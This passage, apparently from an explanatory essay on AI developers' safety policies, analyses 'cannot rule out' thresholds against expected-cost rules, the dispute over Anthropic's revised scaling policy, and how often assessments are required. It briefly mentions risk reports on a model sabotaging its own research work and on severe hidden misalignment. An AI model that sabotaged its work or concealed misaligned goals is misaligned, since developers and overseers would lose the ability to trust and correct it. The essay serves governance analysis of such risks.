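Anthropic had similar trouble with AI research. Its old policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling out that ability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, similar to the one the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. This precaution was relatively easy to take, since writing the report didn't require delaying the model.

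Anthropic later adopted a more demanding threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report that relies on other outlets, says that by 10 November Anthropic had changed the wording of its stock-market filing from "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to "has met". If so, in under a year the company went from finding it hard to rule out that the threshold had been crossed to thinking that it had been, even though the threshold had become harder to reach.

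### What "cannot rule out" implies about losses

Both companies treated a model as dangerous when they couldn't rule the danger out, but neither gave a probability below which they would consider it ruled out. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the word "unlikely". Any such probability implies a loss ratio, even if nobody has thought about one, because it reflects how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to restrict a safe model.

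Take the safeguards from the running example, which prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model and cost 0.05 in inconvenience to users. They are worth using when

0.9 × b × L > 0.05

where b is the probability that the model is dangerous and L is the loss ratio. If L is 100, the developer should use them unless b is below about 0.0006, which would take six independent clean tests starting from 0.20. The table shows the loss ratio implied by other cut-offs. The last column uses the release threshold, for a developer whose only alternative to an ordinary release is to hold the model back.

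| Probability below which the developer considers danger ruled out | Implied loss ratio if it would otherwise add safeguards | Implied loss ratio if it would otherwise hold the model back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 19 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 56 | 999 |

A developer that leaves these safeguards off at a 4% chance of danger is acting as though a dangerous release were hardly worse than a needless delay, and few people would agree with that about biological weapons. So when safeguards impose little burden, the expected-cost rule can be stricter than an ordinary reading of "cannot rule out". Anthropic's decision in May 2025 and OpenAI's tighter controls in August 2026 are easy to defend under either rule.

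The rules differ more as the danger becomes more likely. With a loss ratio of 100 and no further tests available, the expected-cost rule leads to release with safeguards only up to a probability of about 0.086, and to holding the model back above that. A rule that consists only of "add safeguards if you can't rule out the danger" gives the same answer at 0.01 as at 0.50. At 0.50, releasing with these safeguards has an expected loss of 5.05, about ten times that of holding the model back.

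"Cannot rule out" also stops being useful when developers can rule out almost nothing. If a test can never detect 20% of dangerous systems, clean results can't lower the probability of danger in the running example below 4.8%. A developer with a cut-off of 1% would have to treat every such model as dangerous, so the tests could no longer affect its decision. This matters little if the safeguards are easy to apply, because the developer can make them standard, much as OpenAI did for hacking in 2025.

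Inconclusive tests are a much bigger problem when the next set of safeguards is very expensive or doesn't exist. Under Anthropic's old policy, even after the company added one set of safeguards, it had to confirm that the model didn't need the next. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that it was not currently possible to protect a model's weights from the most capable states. If a developer had to provide that protection until it could rule out the corresponding danger, it might never be able to release another model.

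Still, the "cannot rule out" rule makes decisions easier for outsiders to check than the expected-cost rule does. They can ask the developer for its case that a model is safe and judge whether it is convincing. Under an expected-cost rule, the developer can justify almost any decision by adjusting its estimate of the losses, and nobody can check that estimate.

### The argument over Anthropic's new policy

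In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its old policy with one that is closer to an expected-cost rule. The company now publishes *Risk Reports*, which describe its models' dangers and safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses graded judgements, such as calling severe hidden misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely".

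The more controversial change was to the old policy's promise that Anthropic would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to do the latter alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

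In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. In a second post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

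In November, a group including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Weakened" is accurate, because an unconditional promise became a conditional one, but "quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic published its reasons at length. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if all of them have strong ones. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic most.

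The company's argument in effect lowers the loss ratio. Suppose the developer in the running example believes that competitors' models would cause 80% of the same harm anyway. Its loss ratio then falls from 100 to 20, and its release threshold rises from about 1% to about 5%. If every developer reasons this way, each may release a model that it would have held back if the others had held back theirs. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says that only industry-wide rules can solve it. Its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve any Risk Report in which this argument plays a major part.

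Events since February haven't settled the dispute. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. It didn't wait for its competitors, which counts against the idea that a developer can't slow down alone. But a partial pause of two weeks doesn't show that a developer could stop for a year. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its policy had always allowed such a pause, but critics complain that the policy doesn't require one.

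### How often the rules require an assessment

Developers have also changed their rules about when to test. Several early policies based these rules on *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise means the new model improved as much as the previous one would have if the developer had trained it with four times the computing power.

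| Rule | When it calls for an assessment or report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold rise, or after six months of better training and prompting methods |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, plus separate analyses of some models |
| OpenAI, 2023 | At least after every doubling of effective compute |
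| OpenAI, 2025 | Before the outside release of each frontier model, and after significant changes to how people can use one |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | After a sixfold rise, or every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Regularly", and when a model shows an exceptional jump in ability |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Before release and at trigger points the developer sets; an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions |

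Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, developers choose the trigger points for lighter tests during training. They may base these on time, computing power or stage of development. Companies have also moved their own rules from fixed numbers towards judgement.

Anthropic says it dropped the three-month interval because its teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. One round finished three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Testing less often can be the right choice if it improves the tests enough. By the earlier formula for detection lag, a test every three months with a sensitivity of 0.40 finds a new hazard after 6 months on average. A test every six months with a sensitivity of 0.70 takes 5.6 months, but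 if the sensitivity only rose to 0.50, the lag would increase to 9 months. Anthropic hasn't published the sensitivities needed to tell whether its change shortened or lengthened the lag.

The 2026 schedule sets dates for publishing reports, not for running tests. Each Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that the company began using internally the day after that date might not appear in a regular report for seven months. The policy therefore requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but the policy doesn't limit how long Anthropic may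 take to determine this.
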